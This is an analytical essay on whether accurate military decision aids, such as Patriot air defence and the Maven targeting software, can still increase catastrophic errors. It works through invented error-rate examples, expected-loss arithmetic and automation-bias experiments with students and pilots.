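# Accurate decision aids and catastrophic errors in military crises

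## Decision aids in crises and the claim to be tested

A military decision aid is a system that classifies, warns or recommends while a person formally makes the decision. Armed forces have relied on such aids since the Cold War, notably in air and missile defence, where a computer can sort radar contacts faster than any crew. Newer aids, many of them built on artificial intelligence (AI), also propose targets and summarise intelligence. Militaries adopt decision aids to act faster and, they hope, make fewer mistakes. But an aid that errs less often than people could still leave catastrophic errors as frequent as before, or make them more frequent. A catastrophic error is a wrong decision that causes very large and irreversible harm, such as firing on a friendly aircraft or attacking a rival power on a false warning.

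The US military uses the Maven Smart System, software that helps identify targets in sensor data. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match a targeting cell that had needed more than two thousand people in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, the system reportedly brought information to senior US commanders in minutes instead of hours or days.

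### One decision in air defence

Air defence is the older use, and the parts of the problem are easiest to see there. A Patriot battery is a US Army unit that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground, typically with three operators in its control station. They might see a new track, the radar's running record of one moving object, appear on their screen. The computer compares the object's flight profile with stored criteria and gives it the symbol for an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) coming straight at the battery. The computer also sends an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded radio signal that an aircraft can answer to show that it is friendly, but gets no reply. The system recommends an engagement, and an operator has to fire or hold.

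Patriot works this way in its semi-automatic mode, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Army's Patriot Air and Missile Defense System* (2026). The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the crew that shot down a British Tornado jet over Kuwait in March 2003 had about one minute to decide. Reading the screen would have taken part of that time.

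The operator can make a false alarm, which is judging a harmless object hostile, or a miss, which is judging a hostile object harmless. Here a false alarm could mean fratricide, the military term for attacking one's own or allied forces, while a miss could lead to the loss of the battery's radar and crew. A correct IFF reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because the battery will also get no reply if a friendly aircraft loses power or if nobody loaded the codes into the battery's equipment.

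The weight the label deserves also depends on the base rate, which is how often the thing being looked for occurs among the cases examined. According to the Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, Patriot units engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days of the 2003 war, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 for every missile.

Average accuracy, the share of all cases judged correctly, counts every case equally, so it is a poor guide when friendly flights so greatly outnumber enemy missiles. If each of those flights and missiles is one case, a device that labelled everything friendly would score about 99.98 percent and miss all nine missiles. The score also depends on which cases are counted, even when the errors are the same. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put Patriot's fratricide rate in that war at 18 percent of engagements,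 or two in eleven. Measured against the 41,000 sorties, the same two errors come to about one in 20,000.

### Degrees of automation

The FAA's *Automation* (2003), part of the US aviation regulator's design standard, defines automation as a device independently performing a function that a person used to carry out. Automation comes in degrees. SKYbrary, an aviation safety reference, prints a scale for air traffic controllers that starts with a computer that offers no help, moves through computers that suggest or recommend, and goes on to computers that act and tell the human afterwards. Four degrees are enough for weapons and warnings, and they are easiest to tell apart by what happens if the operator does nothing.

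| Degree | What the system does | If the operator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Informs | Displays and labels objects | No shot |
| Recommends | Proposes an action and waits for approval | No shot |
| Acts unless stopped | Proceeds by itself but allows a veto | It fires |
| Acts alone | Selects and engages without further input | It fires, with no provision for a veto |

Patriot can run at either of the two middle degrees. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on the system for more than 35 years, explains the difference in *Patriot Wars* (2017). In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, whereas in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Specialists call the first arrangement "in the loop" control and the second "on the loop". The system still has the automatic mode, but the Army no longer uses it because of past fratricides.

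The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself once someone has activated it, and it is operator-supervised if an operator can step in and end an engagement. These categories fit missiles and drones better than they fit advice. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that AI which proposes courses of action to a commander has no clear place among them. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon, in a memorandum, to review and update the directive within 90 days.

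A weapon's degree of autonomy depends on how people use it as well as how it is engineered. The Altius drone, made by the US company Anduril, can carry out a whole mission autonomously, and the company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop. But its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security describes this as a military using a potentially autonomous weapon as a semi-autonomous one. A system can also operate with more autonomy than intended. Hawley concludes from the Patriot experience that an automated system with a badly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system", regardless of how the manual describes it.

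Systems with the same degree of automation can also automate different parts of the work. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished between gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. They also stressed that automation changes what people do and does not simply replace them. Patriot's semi-automatic mode leaves the choice to a human but automates most of the gathering and analysis before it. The operator who approves or rejects a recommendation therefore judges it largely on information processed by the same computer that produced it.

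Systems that inform or recommend are decision aids in the ordinary sense. A system that acts unless stopped is a borderline case because the operator still formally makes the decision, but makes it by default when time runs out.

### Better than which humans?

"Better than human" sounds like a single standard, but it covers at least four, and an aid can meet one while failing the others.

The lowest standard for calling an aid better than human is that it beats the average person working unaided, and that average depends on who is tested. Kahn and colleagues asked participants to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In five practice rounds without time pressure, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, were right 77 percent of the time on average. A sample of 702 members of the public, similar in age and education,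 averaged 52 percent, which is about chance. An aid with 65 percent accuracy would therefore be more accurate than the average participant from the public but less accurate than the average cadet.

An aid that outperformed the average cadet could still lower the performance of a unit that had put its best people at the screen. Individual cadets scored from zero to 100 percent in practice, though some of that spread must be luck because each had only five rounds.

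An even harder standard is the full crew with its checks. A Patriot battery normally has links to a battalion headquarters, and its operators can use outside information that the computer lacks. If an aid displaces some of this checking, its error rate should be compared with that of the whole arrangement, which is not zero either. Ray Ramos, who led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009, recalls in *We Shot the Wrong People* (2026) a long firefight in which radio intercepts, snipers with high-power scopes and a machine-gun team all indicated that the enemy was in the same place. Ramos authorised them to engage, but the fire went to the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks an aid that fused the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome, but opposes handing the decision itself to a machine.

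Finally, an aid may be better only on the test set, the examples its developers used to measure its performance. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* cites a warning from Arthur Holland Michel, of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, that real battlefields will always vary more than the limited data developers use to build and check a system. A high test score is useful evidence of how an aid performs on cases like those in the test, but a crisis may present different ones.

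### What marks a crisis decision

The most obvious feature of a military crisis is how little time there is to decide. A Patriot launcher can be ready to fire in less than nine seconds, and its operators may wait a very long time before a warning comes. Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre after the 2003 war, described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

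Crisis cases also tend to be unusual. For example, an aircraft has lost its IFF, or a civilian flight has strayed into a battle. Engineers call an algorithm brittle when it cannot handle unusual or ambiguous situations reliably. Ramos and Hawley disagree about how common these situations are in the air. Ramos considers the sky structured and predictable, and thinks urban street combat is harder for a machine. Hawley, with Patriot in mind, calls the lower air cluttered and ambiguous compared with the edge of space, where an earlier American missile defence was meant to fight. Both views can be right if the sky is usually easy for a classifier but occasionally hard.

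Those occasions leave few past examples to learn from. Nine ballistic missiles in a month of war is a small sample for training either a crew or a computer, and there is no sample for an attack with nuclear missiles. The results are also irreversible, so designers can't use the usual method of trying a system, watching it fail and correcting it.

Unlike the weather, an enemy who learns what a decision aid looks for can fool it by imitating or avoiding those signs. The Department of Defense directive lists jamming, spoofing and decoys among the causes of weapon failure, alongside software errors and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

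Crisis decisions also include escalation decisions, which are choices that could start a conflict or raise its level, such as boarding a rival's ship or launching missiles on warning of an attack. The commander may have hours or only minutes to decide. The other marks are usually all present, and the possible harm is far greater than the loss of one aircraft.

### The argument

Worries about AI decision support are common. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) lists several: that it may aggravate human biases, increase harm to civilians, weaken human control of weapons or undermine strategic thinking. The claim to be tested is narrower and has four premises.

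1. The aid errs less often than unaided people, on average.
2. Operators follow the aid, or stop checking it, even when it is wrong.
3. The aid's remaining errors gather in unusual cases, and crises produce unusual cases.
4. Those errors cost the most, and they can repeat across all the operators who use the same aid.

Therefore catastrophic errors may not become rarer when a military adopts the aid, and they may become more common.

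The first premise accepts the main point made by the aid's supporters, that the aid is accurate, so that the argument can test whether the rest of their case follows. Someone who thinks the aid is inaccurate doesn't need this argument.

The second premise concerns automation bias, which is relying on an aid's output instead of checking for oneself, so that the aid's errors become the operator's. The operator may act on wrong advice (a commission error) or fail to act because the aid gave no alert (an omission error). A related problem, complacency, is monitoring an automated system less closely than its reliability warrants. Expertise may not protect against automation bias, since Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable users into obvious errors. But people also show algorithm aversion, rejecting an algorithm's advice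 although it is more reliable than the alternative. Where aversion prevails, the second premise is false and the danger is that operators ignore good advice. And if operators could tell good advice from bad, they would use the aid as a second opinion and catch most of its errors before acting on them.

The argument depends most on the third premise, which is easy to state too weakly. People also do worse in unusual cases, so the aid must lose its advantage over them in those cases, or at least enough of it that the operator's reduced checking outweighs what remains. If the aid kept the same advantage everywhere, fewer errors overall would mean fewer catastrophic ones.

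Repetition in the fourth premise means correlated errors, which are errors that several people or systems make on the same cases more often than they would by chance. A hundred operators judging alone will make somewhat different mistakes. If they all use the same software, one flaw can mislead them all on the same day, and a colleague who checks the same display may not catch the error.

Even if all four premises are granted, they support only a "may" in the conclusion, because they give the direction of the effects but not their size. A large enough gain in accuracy could outweigh everything else. A crisis with the aid should be compared with the same crisis without it, counting missed attacks as well as wrongful shots. Patriot's record in 2003 includes fratricide, but it also includes nine engagements of incoming missiles. The Defense Science Board assessed eight of these as successful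 and the ninth as probably successful, and none of the nine missiles did any damage or killed anyone on the coalition side.

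## How an aid can make fewer errors and more catastrophic ones

Invented numbers are enough to test whether the conclusion can follow from the four premises, and they show which quantities matter.

### A better average with worse rare cases

An imaginary air-defence unit, with invented error rates, judges 10,000 tracks during a crisis. All the tracks are friendly, so the example leaves out missed hostile aircraft for now. On 9,900 routine tracks, the aircraft answers the IFF query and keeps to a known route, so a wrong "hostile" label does little harm because somebody notices the contradiction before anyone fires. The other 100 are aircraft in unusual circumstances, perhaps with a dead transponder or far off their planned route. Nothing else on the screen contradicts a wrong label on these tracks, so an error is catastrophic.

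People working unaided err on 2 percent of the routine tracks and 10 percent of the unusual ones. The aid errs on 0.2 percent of the routine tracks and 30 percent of the unusual ones.

| Who judges | Errors on 9,900 routine tracks | Catastrophic errors on 100 unusual tracks | All errors | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People unaided | 198 | 10 | 208 | 97.9% |
| The aid, with operators accepting every label | about 20 | 30 | about 50 | 99.5% |

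A unit that adopts this aid and follows it makes three quarters fewer errors overall but three times as many catastrophic ones. The increase barely affects the average because the routine group is 99 times as large as the unusual one.

The number of catastrophic errors depends only on the error rates on unusual tracks, which are 30 percent for the aid and 10 percent for people. The aid would triple the catastrophic errors even if it were perfect on routine tracks. If it erred on 9 percent of unusual tracks, it would reduce them slightly, even if it were mediocre on routine ones. So the figure to ask a developer for is the aid's error rate on unusual tracks, along with people's error rate on the same tracks. An ordinary trial estimates the aid's rate poorly because only 100 of every 10,000 tracks are unusual, and measuring rarer errors takes far more trials.

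Average error rates also change with the mix of cases. With these rates, once more than about 8 percent of tracks are unusual, the aid makes more errors overall than people do. Testing during a quiet month would not reveal this. Patriot crews faced a change in the mix in 2003. According to Brookings, the batteries were deployed on the assumption that they would face heavy missile attacks, but the sky above them was full of allied aircraft.

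Medical imaging models can be accurate overall but much less accurate on some kinds of cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its accuracy was measured by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random X-ray showing the condition above a random one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain, the common treatment, and 0.77 on patients who did not. About 80 percent of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall score mostly reflected patients whom doctors had already treated, although an untreated collapsed lung is the one that threatens life. Another model caught 98.1 percent of 643 hip fractures but only 90 percent of the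 38 subtle ones, so 6 percent of the fractures accounted for nearly a third of the misses.

These results show that a model can be weakest where errors do the most harm. They don't show that people would have done better, because no radiologists read the same films. But Oakden-Rayner and colleagues point out that human experts put great effort into learning the rare and dangerous variants of a disease, which is a reason to expect a model's advantage over them to disappear or reverse on those variants.

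Developers could report the two rates separately but often do not. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the standard leaderboards for language models for rarely breaking scores down by group, although accuracy on the worst group often differs sharply from the average. A test made up only of hard cases has the opposite weakness. *ClinEdge* (2026), a set of 32 deliberately difficult patient cases for AI models, warns against ever reading its failure rates as everyday error rates. In the imaginary unit, a hard-case test would produce the 30 percent figure and an ordinary benchmark would produce the 99.5 percent figure, and both would be correct.

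For the claim to hold, the aid must add at least as many catastrophic errors as it prevents. It isn't enough for its errors to be strange or avoidable. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015) asked what to think of self-driving cars that cut road deaths by 90 percent if a human driver could easily have prevented the remaining 10 percent. The example raises a good question about blame, but the catastrophes in it still fall by 90 percent.

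### What the operator adds

The table assumes that operators accept whatever the aid tells them. In practice they accept some labels and overrule others, and the team's error rate depends on both habits. For friendly tracks, let *a* be the aid's false-hostile rate, *g* the chance that the operator accepts a false "hostile", and *f* the chance that the operator overrides a correct "friendly". The team then judges a friendly track hostile at the rate

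*a·g + (1 − a)·f*

The left-hand term covers tracks on which the aid is wrong and the operator goes along with it. The right-hand term covers tracks on which the aid is right and the operator overrules it. (The formula leaves open how far to believe any single "hostile" label, which by Bayes' rule also depends on how many real enemies are about.)

Suppose the aid errs on 1 percent of friendly tracks and unaided people err on 2 percent (again, invented figures). An operator who accepts everything has *g* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the team errs on 1 percent, half the unaided rate. An operator who checked well would do better still, but over-trust alone can't do worse than having no aid, provided that the aid is better than people on every kind of case. Automation bias raises the number of catastrophic errors only where the aid is less accurate than the person who defers to it.

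Another operator might accept every "hostile" label but ignore every "friendly" label and judge those tracks unaided. Then *g* = 1 and *f* = 2 percent, so the team's rate is 1 percent plus 99 percent of 2 percent, or about 3 percent. That is worse than either the aid or the operator alone, because the team makes all of the aid's false alarms and nearly all of the operator's. An operator who fears an incoming missile could easily fall into this habit. Correct "friendly" labels are so numerous that, with *g* = 1, overriding just over one in a hundred of them cancels the aid's whole benefit.

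*Beyond AI advice* (2026), which covers ten data sets, reports behavior that differs from both extremes. People made an initial choice and then saw the AI's advice. They kept a correct first choice 80 percent of the time when the advice was wrong, but replaced a wrong first choice only 34 percent of the time when the advice was right. If operators behaved this way, and their mistakes were unrelated to the aid's, the team in the last example would err on about 1.5 percent of friendly tracks, compared with 2 percent for unaided people and 1 percent for the aid alone.

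If operators apply the same habits to the 10,000 tracks, total errors fall from 208 to about 148, while catastrophic errors rise from 10 to about 13. Stubborn operators lose much of the aid's benefit on routine tracks and avoid most, though not all, of its harm on unusual ones. The laboratory results are only a rough guide to behaviour in a Patriot battery. A Patriot operator sees the computer's label from the start and has no earlier judgement to hold on to, so *g* could be much higher.

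Operators can also go wrong by counting the same evidence twice. If an operator's suspicion and the aid's label both rest on one ambiguous radar return, they amount to less than two independent reasons to fire. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) model a worker who ignores such overlap and simply adds the two. If the worker trusts the aid fully and already holds more than half of the evidence it uses, a more capable aid can make the worker less accurate. Their formula also implies that such a worker does worse with the aid than without it only if the aid is less accurate than the worker alone. Double counting, like blind trust, therefore does harm on the kinds of track where the aid is weak.

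### More decisions

An aid can lower the error rate and still raise the number of errors if it leads people to make more decisions. For example, 100 decisions with a 2 percent error rate yield two expected errors, while 300 decisions with a 1 percent error rate yield three. The expected number of errors rises whenever the number of decisions grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls.

According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. CSIS also maintains that Maven can speed up targeting without sacrificing judgement. But even if each target gets the same quality of judgement as before, striking ten times as many targets would lead to ten times as many mistaken strikes. The error rate would have to fall by 90%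 to keep the number of mistaken strikes the same.

But striking faster doesn't necessarily mean striking more targets. If commanders would have struck the same thousand targets over ten days without the aid, it has concentrated the same errors in one day without adding any. It adds errors only if commanders go on to strike targets they would otherwise have left alone. Figures for the first day of a war can't show which of these happened.

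The number of chances for error can also grow without anyone deciding to fire more. The Defense Science Board noted that 41,000 coalition flights and about 60 Patriot units in 2003 created millions of possible observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very improbable failure could kill. If every unit had seen every flight once, a failure rate of one in a million would have produced two or three failures in 2.46 million observations.

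### Expected loss

Average accuracy can't register any of this, but expected loss can. For each kind of case, multiply the number of cases by the error rate and by the cost of one error, then add up the results:

*expected loss = Σ (number of cases × error rate × cost per error)*

The idea matches the usual definition of risk in weapons engineering. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines the risk of a failure by its probability and its consequences, and notes that the consequences depend on the task and the surroundings as well as the machine.

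For the imaginary unit, count an error on a routine track as a loss of 1 and an error on an unusual track as a loss of *C*. The expected loss is then 198 + 10*C* for people and about 20 + 30*C* for the aid. If *C* is 1, the aid has the lower loss, 50 against 208, which matches the ranking by average accuracy. The two are level when *C* is about 9. If shooting down a friendly aircraft is a thousand times worse than a label that somebody corrects in time, the aid's loss is about 30,000 and the people's about 10,200. Readers can use this comparison without agreeing on exactly how bad it is to lose an aircrew, as long as they agree on whether it is worse than about nine wrong labels.

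Counting missed enemy missiles as well as fratricides can reverse the result. Suppose there are some enemy missiles in addition to the 10,000 friendly tracks, people miss 20 percent of the missiles and the aid misses 1 percent, and a miss is as bad as a fratricide. With ten missiles, people make 12 catastrophic errors (10 fratricides and 2 misses) and the aid makes about 30. With two hundred missiles, people make 50 (10 fratricides and 40 misses) and the aid makes 32 (30 fratricides and 2 misses). The aid now makes fewer catastrophic errors, although its error rates have not changed.

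The Defense Science Board made a similar point about Patriot in 2003. It considered the system's largely automatic operation necessary against heavy missile attacks but poorly suited to a war with only nine missiles. A commander choosing an aid, or a mode for it, therefore has to guess what kind of attack will come.

In one radiology study, the more accurate of two setups also produced more dangerous errors. Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, put 200 questions to 34 language models. A radiologist had already marked as high-risk the wrong answers that could plausibly lead to real harm. With background text from a single search, the models averaged 76.0 percent accuracy and gave high-risk answers 9.6 percent of the time. With a report from a multi-step search, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and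 the rate of high-risk answers rose to 10.3 percent. Anyone who considers a high-risk error more than four times as bad as another error should prefer the single search, despite its lower accuracy.

The difference is small, between one and two questions in 200, and it depends on how strict the category is. For the stricter category of answers that directly support an unsafe diagnosis or recommendation, the multi-step search did slightly better, with 1.6 percent against 1.9. The result shows that the two rankings can differ in practice, but it is weak evidence that they often do.

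In theory, high stakes should make operators more careful, which would reduce the problem. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models this choice. A correct decision scores 1 point, a mistake loses β points, and working the case out oneself loses λ points for the effort. A person who is right with probability *p* should accept the aid's answer only if the aid's confidence is at least *p* − λ/(1 + β). If a mistake loses 1 point, someone who is right 95 percent of the time and would lose 0.5 points for the effort should accept any answer in which the aid is at least 70 percent confident. If a mistake loses 99 points, the threshold rises to 94.5 percent, almost the person's own accuracy.

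The model assumes that people are equally accurate on all cases and that the aid's confidence accurately reflects its reliability. Both assumptions are doubtful in a crisis. Wind and colleagues measured confidence by how consistently a model repeated its answer. When the model had no outside text, its confidence averaged 95 percent on correct answers and 88 percent on high-risk wrong ones, a gap too small to help an operator much in telling them apart. Bansal and colleagues also tried training classifiers for the team's benefit instead of for accuracy, with mixed results. On hospital records, the linear classifier trained this way was 0.4 points less accurate at predicting deaths. It raised the team's calculated payoff from 0.69 to 0.76, but the payoff counted from actual outcomes fell from 0.80 to about 0.77.

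### How often the arithmetic favours the aid

A defender of decision aids can fairly object that the invented numbers were chosen to make the aid look bad. If the aid's error rate on unusual tracks were 5 percent instead of 30, it would reduce catastrophic errors from ten to five. The arithmetic gives no reason to think 30 percent is more likely than 5.

Experiments give the defender a good deal of support. Kong and colleagues analysed 643 people answering multiple-choice questions with help from one of two language models. The help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, even though people gave the AI only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) reports a question-answering experiment in which people alone got slightly more than a third of the answers right, while teams of people and AI got 81.7 percent. People switched from a wrong answer to a correct AI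 suggestion far more often than from a correct answer to a wrong suggestion. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports that reviewers followed some bad recommendations but caught most of them, and that they gained more from good advice than they lost from bad.

A team of people and AI can do worse than the AI alone and still do better than people alone, so the best-known result on the other side is less damaging than it sounds. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which teams did worse on average than the better of the two working alone, which is often the AI. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example from the same meta-analysis, in which the AI alone scored 73 percent, the team 69 and people alone 55. The team failed by the meta-analysis's measure, but a military that had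 only people before would have gained 14 points.

Most of this evidence, though, counts every error equally, so it supports the first premise but doesn't show what happens to the worst errors. The radiology study is more relevant because it counted high-risk errors separately, and its results mostly favour the defender. All four arrangements that supplied evidence or search results raised accuracy and reduced high-risk errors, compared with models that worked without outside text. The largest gain came from short explanations written by clinicians, which raised accuracy from 73.5 to 94.1 percent and cut high-risk errors from 12.0 to 2.6 percent. The clinicians knew the right answers when they wrote the explanations, so a system in real use could not be expected to do as well.

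It is therefore fair to assume at first that a more accurate aid also makes fewer catastrophic errors. Anyone who claims the opposite about a particular aid should be able to identify what makes it an exception.

### What has to be true

The expected number of catastrophic errors is the number of dangerous cases, times the chance that the operator and aid together get such a case wrong, times the chance that no later check catches the mistake. When a military adopts an aid, this number can stay level or rise only if at least one of four conditions holds. None of them guarantees that result, because one factor can improve enough to offset another getting worse.

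1. **The aid is no better than people on the dangerous cases.** It may be far better on all the others. This is the case-mix example, and the harm is greatest if operators defer to the aid.
2. **Operators lose the aid's advantage.** The aid is better even on the dangerous cases, but operators ignore it or follow it selectively, for instance by accepting every "hostile" and second-guessing "friendly".
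3. **Dangerous decisions multiply.** The aid leads people to take on more of them, by enough to outweigh a lower error rate on each.
4. **Later checks catch fewer mistakes.** A headquarters may drop a check because the aid seems reliable, or the check may remain but suffer from correlated errors, in which case the chance that both fail is higher than the product of their separate failure rates. Using different software offers only partial protection: on the 15 worst questions in the radiology study, between 18 and 33 of the 34 models chose a high-risk answer. Scharre describes the extreme case for identical software, in which a flaw shared by all autonomous weapons of one type makes large numbers of them fail at the same time.

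## Automation bias: what the experiments show

Catastrophic errors tripled in the imaginary air-defence unit because its operators accepted every label. Since the early 1990s psychologists have measured how readily real people do the same, first in flight simulators and more recently in radiology. People follow wrong advice often enough to matter, but it is less clear how often the resulting errors cancel the benefit of right advice.

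### Attention and decisions

Complacency is a fault of attention, while automation bias appears in decisions. A Patriot operator who stops looking at the altitude readings after six hours of correct labels is complacent, even if every label that day is right. Automation bias does harm only when the aid errs. An operator makes a commission error by firing at a cruising airliner that the computer has labeled a missile, although the altitude readout contradicts the label. An operator makes an omission error by doing nothing when an aircraft dives at the battery and the computer raises no alarm, although the track is on the screen.

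In both examples the operator had evidence against the computer. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) treats such evidence as part of the definition, so an operator who follows a wrong label with nothing to contradict it has made a mistake but isn't biased. The paper calls the bias weak if the operator never consults the evidence, and strong if the operator sees it and defers to the machine anyway. Weak bias looks much like complacency. An instruction to look at the altitude might correct weak bias, but it wouldn't help an operator who has already looked.

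### A flight task with an imperfect aid

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared students on a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. Each of the 80 students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. When a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, the student had to press the correct button. Half of the students had an aid that announced these events and gave instructions for responding. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

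Each student faced 100 events. The aid failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, gives the average scores, which can be converted to errors per student by subtraction.

| Events | Errors without the aid | Errors with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 on which the aid was right | 16.2 | 5.0 |
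| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 0.2 | 2.4 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | almost none | 3.9 |
| All 100 | 16.3 | 11.3 |

Students with the aid made about 30 percent fewer errors overall, but more than half of their errors came on the twelve events where the aid failed. The aid was worth having if all errors were equally harmful, but students would have been better off without it if an error on one of those twelve events was more than about 1.8 times as harmful as an error elsewhere.

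Skitka and colleagues wrote in their article's abstract that people without the aid outperformed people with it. That is true of the occasions when the aid failed, but not of the whole task.

The twelve events were no harder than the others for anyone who looked at the gauges, so the experiment separates the effect of following an aid from the effect of difficult cases. In a real crisis, the two effects would usually occur together. The scoring was lenient on the six unannounced events, where any button press counted as noticing, but the same rule applied to both groups. The students' errors were not lethal, which may have made checking seem less worthwhile.

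On average, the students followed 65 percent of the wrong instructions, while the people in *Beyond AI advice* gave up only 20 percent of their correct first choices. The tasks were very different, and the students, like a Patriot crew, also had no first answer of their own to defend.

### Professional pilots

Even airline pilots, who have years of training and much more to lose from a mistake, can follow wrong automated advice. Jovchevski and colleagues describe an experiment that Mosier and colleagues published in 1992, in which an electronic checklist advised pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a simulated engine fire. Seventy-five percent did so, although the cockpit instruments contradicted the advice. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25 percent shut down the wrong engine.

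Mosier, Skitka, Heers and Burdick (1998) tested pilots again, this time with a false engine-fire message that no other instrument supported. Nearly all of them shut the engine down, and some later remembered other signs of fire that had not been present. A crew may therefore tell an accident investigator, honestly but wrongly, that they checked the computer against other evidence. Experience didn't reliably help, since the more experienced pilots in the study were more prone to omission errors.

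Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, extended the argument to the military in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004). She defines automation bias to include both disregarding contradictory information and failing to search for it after accepting the computer's solution. People are less likely to search when they have little time. Cummings concluded that high levels of automation suit rigid tasks in which the system seldom fails, but are unwise in military command, where conditions change quickly and no aid is perfectly reliable. Much of the supporting evidence came from aviation. Her conclusion is plausible for air defence, but the rates of automation bias measured in cockpits may not apply there, because a pilot with a false fire warning usually has another engine and some minutes to think.

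### Why people stop checking

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias and argued that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. They drew on three explanations: people have other tasks to attend to, they learn to trust an aid that is usually right, and they treat it as a colleague who shares the responsibility.

The best-known evidence for divided attention comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993). Their participants flew a simulator for four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engines for faults, and they had to catch any fault the system missed. For one group the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5 or about 56 percent. For the other it switched between those two levels every ten minutes. The group with varying reliability caught 82 percent of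 the faults the system missed, and the constant group caught only 33 percent. When participants only had to watch the engine display, they caught nearly all of the missed faults with either kind of system.

The combination of a constantly reliable aid and a second task thus seems to produce complacency. The constant and varying systems had about the same average reliability, so the gap between 82 and 33 percent comes from whether reliability stayed constant, and is not evidence that people watch a more reliable aid less closely.

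Later work suggests that divided attention only partly explains automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with a single task, such as reading an electrocardiogram or looking for cancer on a scan. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, clinicians missed prescribing errors that the software had not flagged and acted on alerts that were wrong. Contrary to the experimenters' expectations, interruptions and more complex tasks made no difference. The results of the flight task also fit this explanation poorly. If the aid had let students move their attention from the gauges to the joystick, they should have steered better than the others, but they did not.

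Learned trust has a similar difficulty as an explanation, because the students relied too much on the aid even though they underestimated it. They thought it announced about 81 percent of events and gave the right instruction about 82 percent of the time, when the true figure was 94 percent for both. Trust did matter in another sense, since students who believed that the aid made them more accurate followed more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.59). Perhaps people can doubt a machine in general and still find it easier in the moment to follow its instructions.

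The evidence for shared responsibility as a cause of these errors is mostly correlational. In Skitka's report, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). Some may have formed this view after noticing how little they had checked. In the 1998 pilot study, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect, but pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors.

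Skitka also tested whether a second person helps. Forty-eight students worked alone and another 96 worked in pairs, with one flying and the other helping to watch the instruments while doing multiplication problems. The pairs did no better or worse than the students working alone. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Having a second person watch the instruments may have helped about as much as relying on that person hurt, but the experiment couldn't separate the two effects. Either way, the result weakens the case for a military to count a second crew member as an independent check.

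Alberdi (2009) objects to the word "over-reliance" because it suggests a single cause and cure when several mechanisms may be involved. This seems right. Someone who checks a 94-percent-reliable aid less often than a 60-percent-reliable one is using their attention sensibly, but will still miss some failures. Others look at a reading that contradicts the aid and fail to take it in. More training or stricter procedures would help only some of these people.

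### Do better aids hide their failures better?

Many specialists believe that the better an aid is, the worse people become at catching its rare failures. "Better" can mean that the aid is more reliable (right more often) or that it takes over more of the work, and these two versions of the claim need different evidence.

The main evidence on the second version is Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey's (2014) meta-analysis of 18 experiments. As automation took over more of the work, people performed better and had less to do while it functioned properly. When it failed, they performed worse, and they also understood less of what was going on. These problems were most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is close to that boundary.

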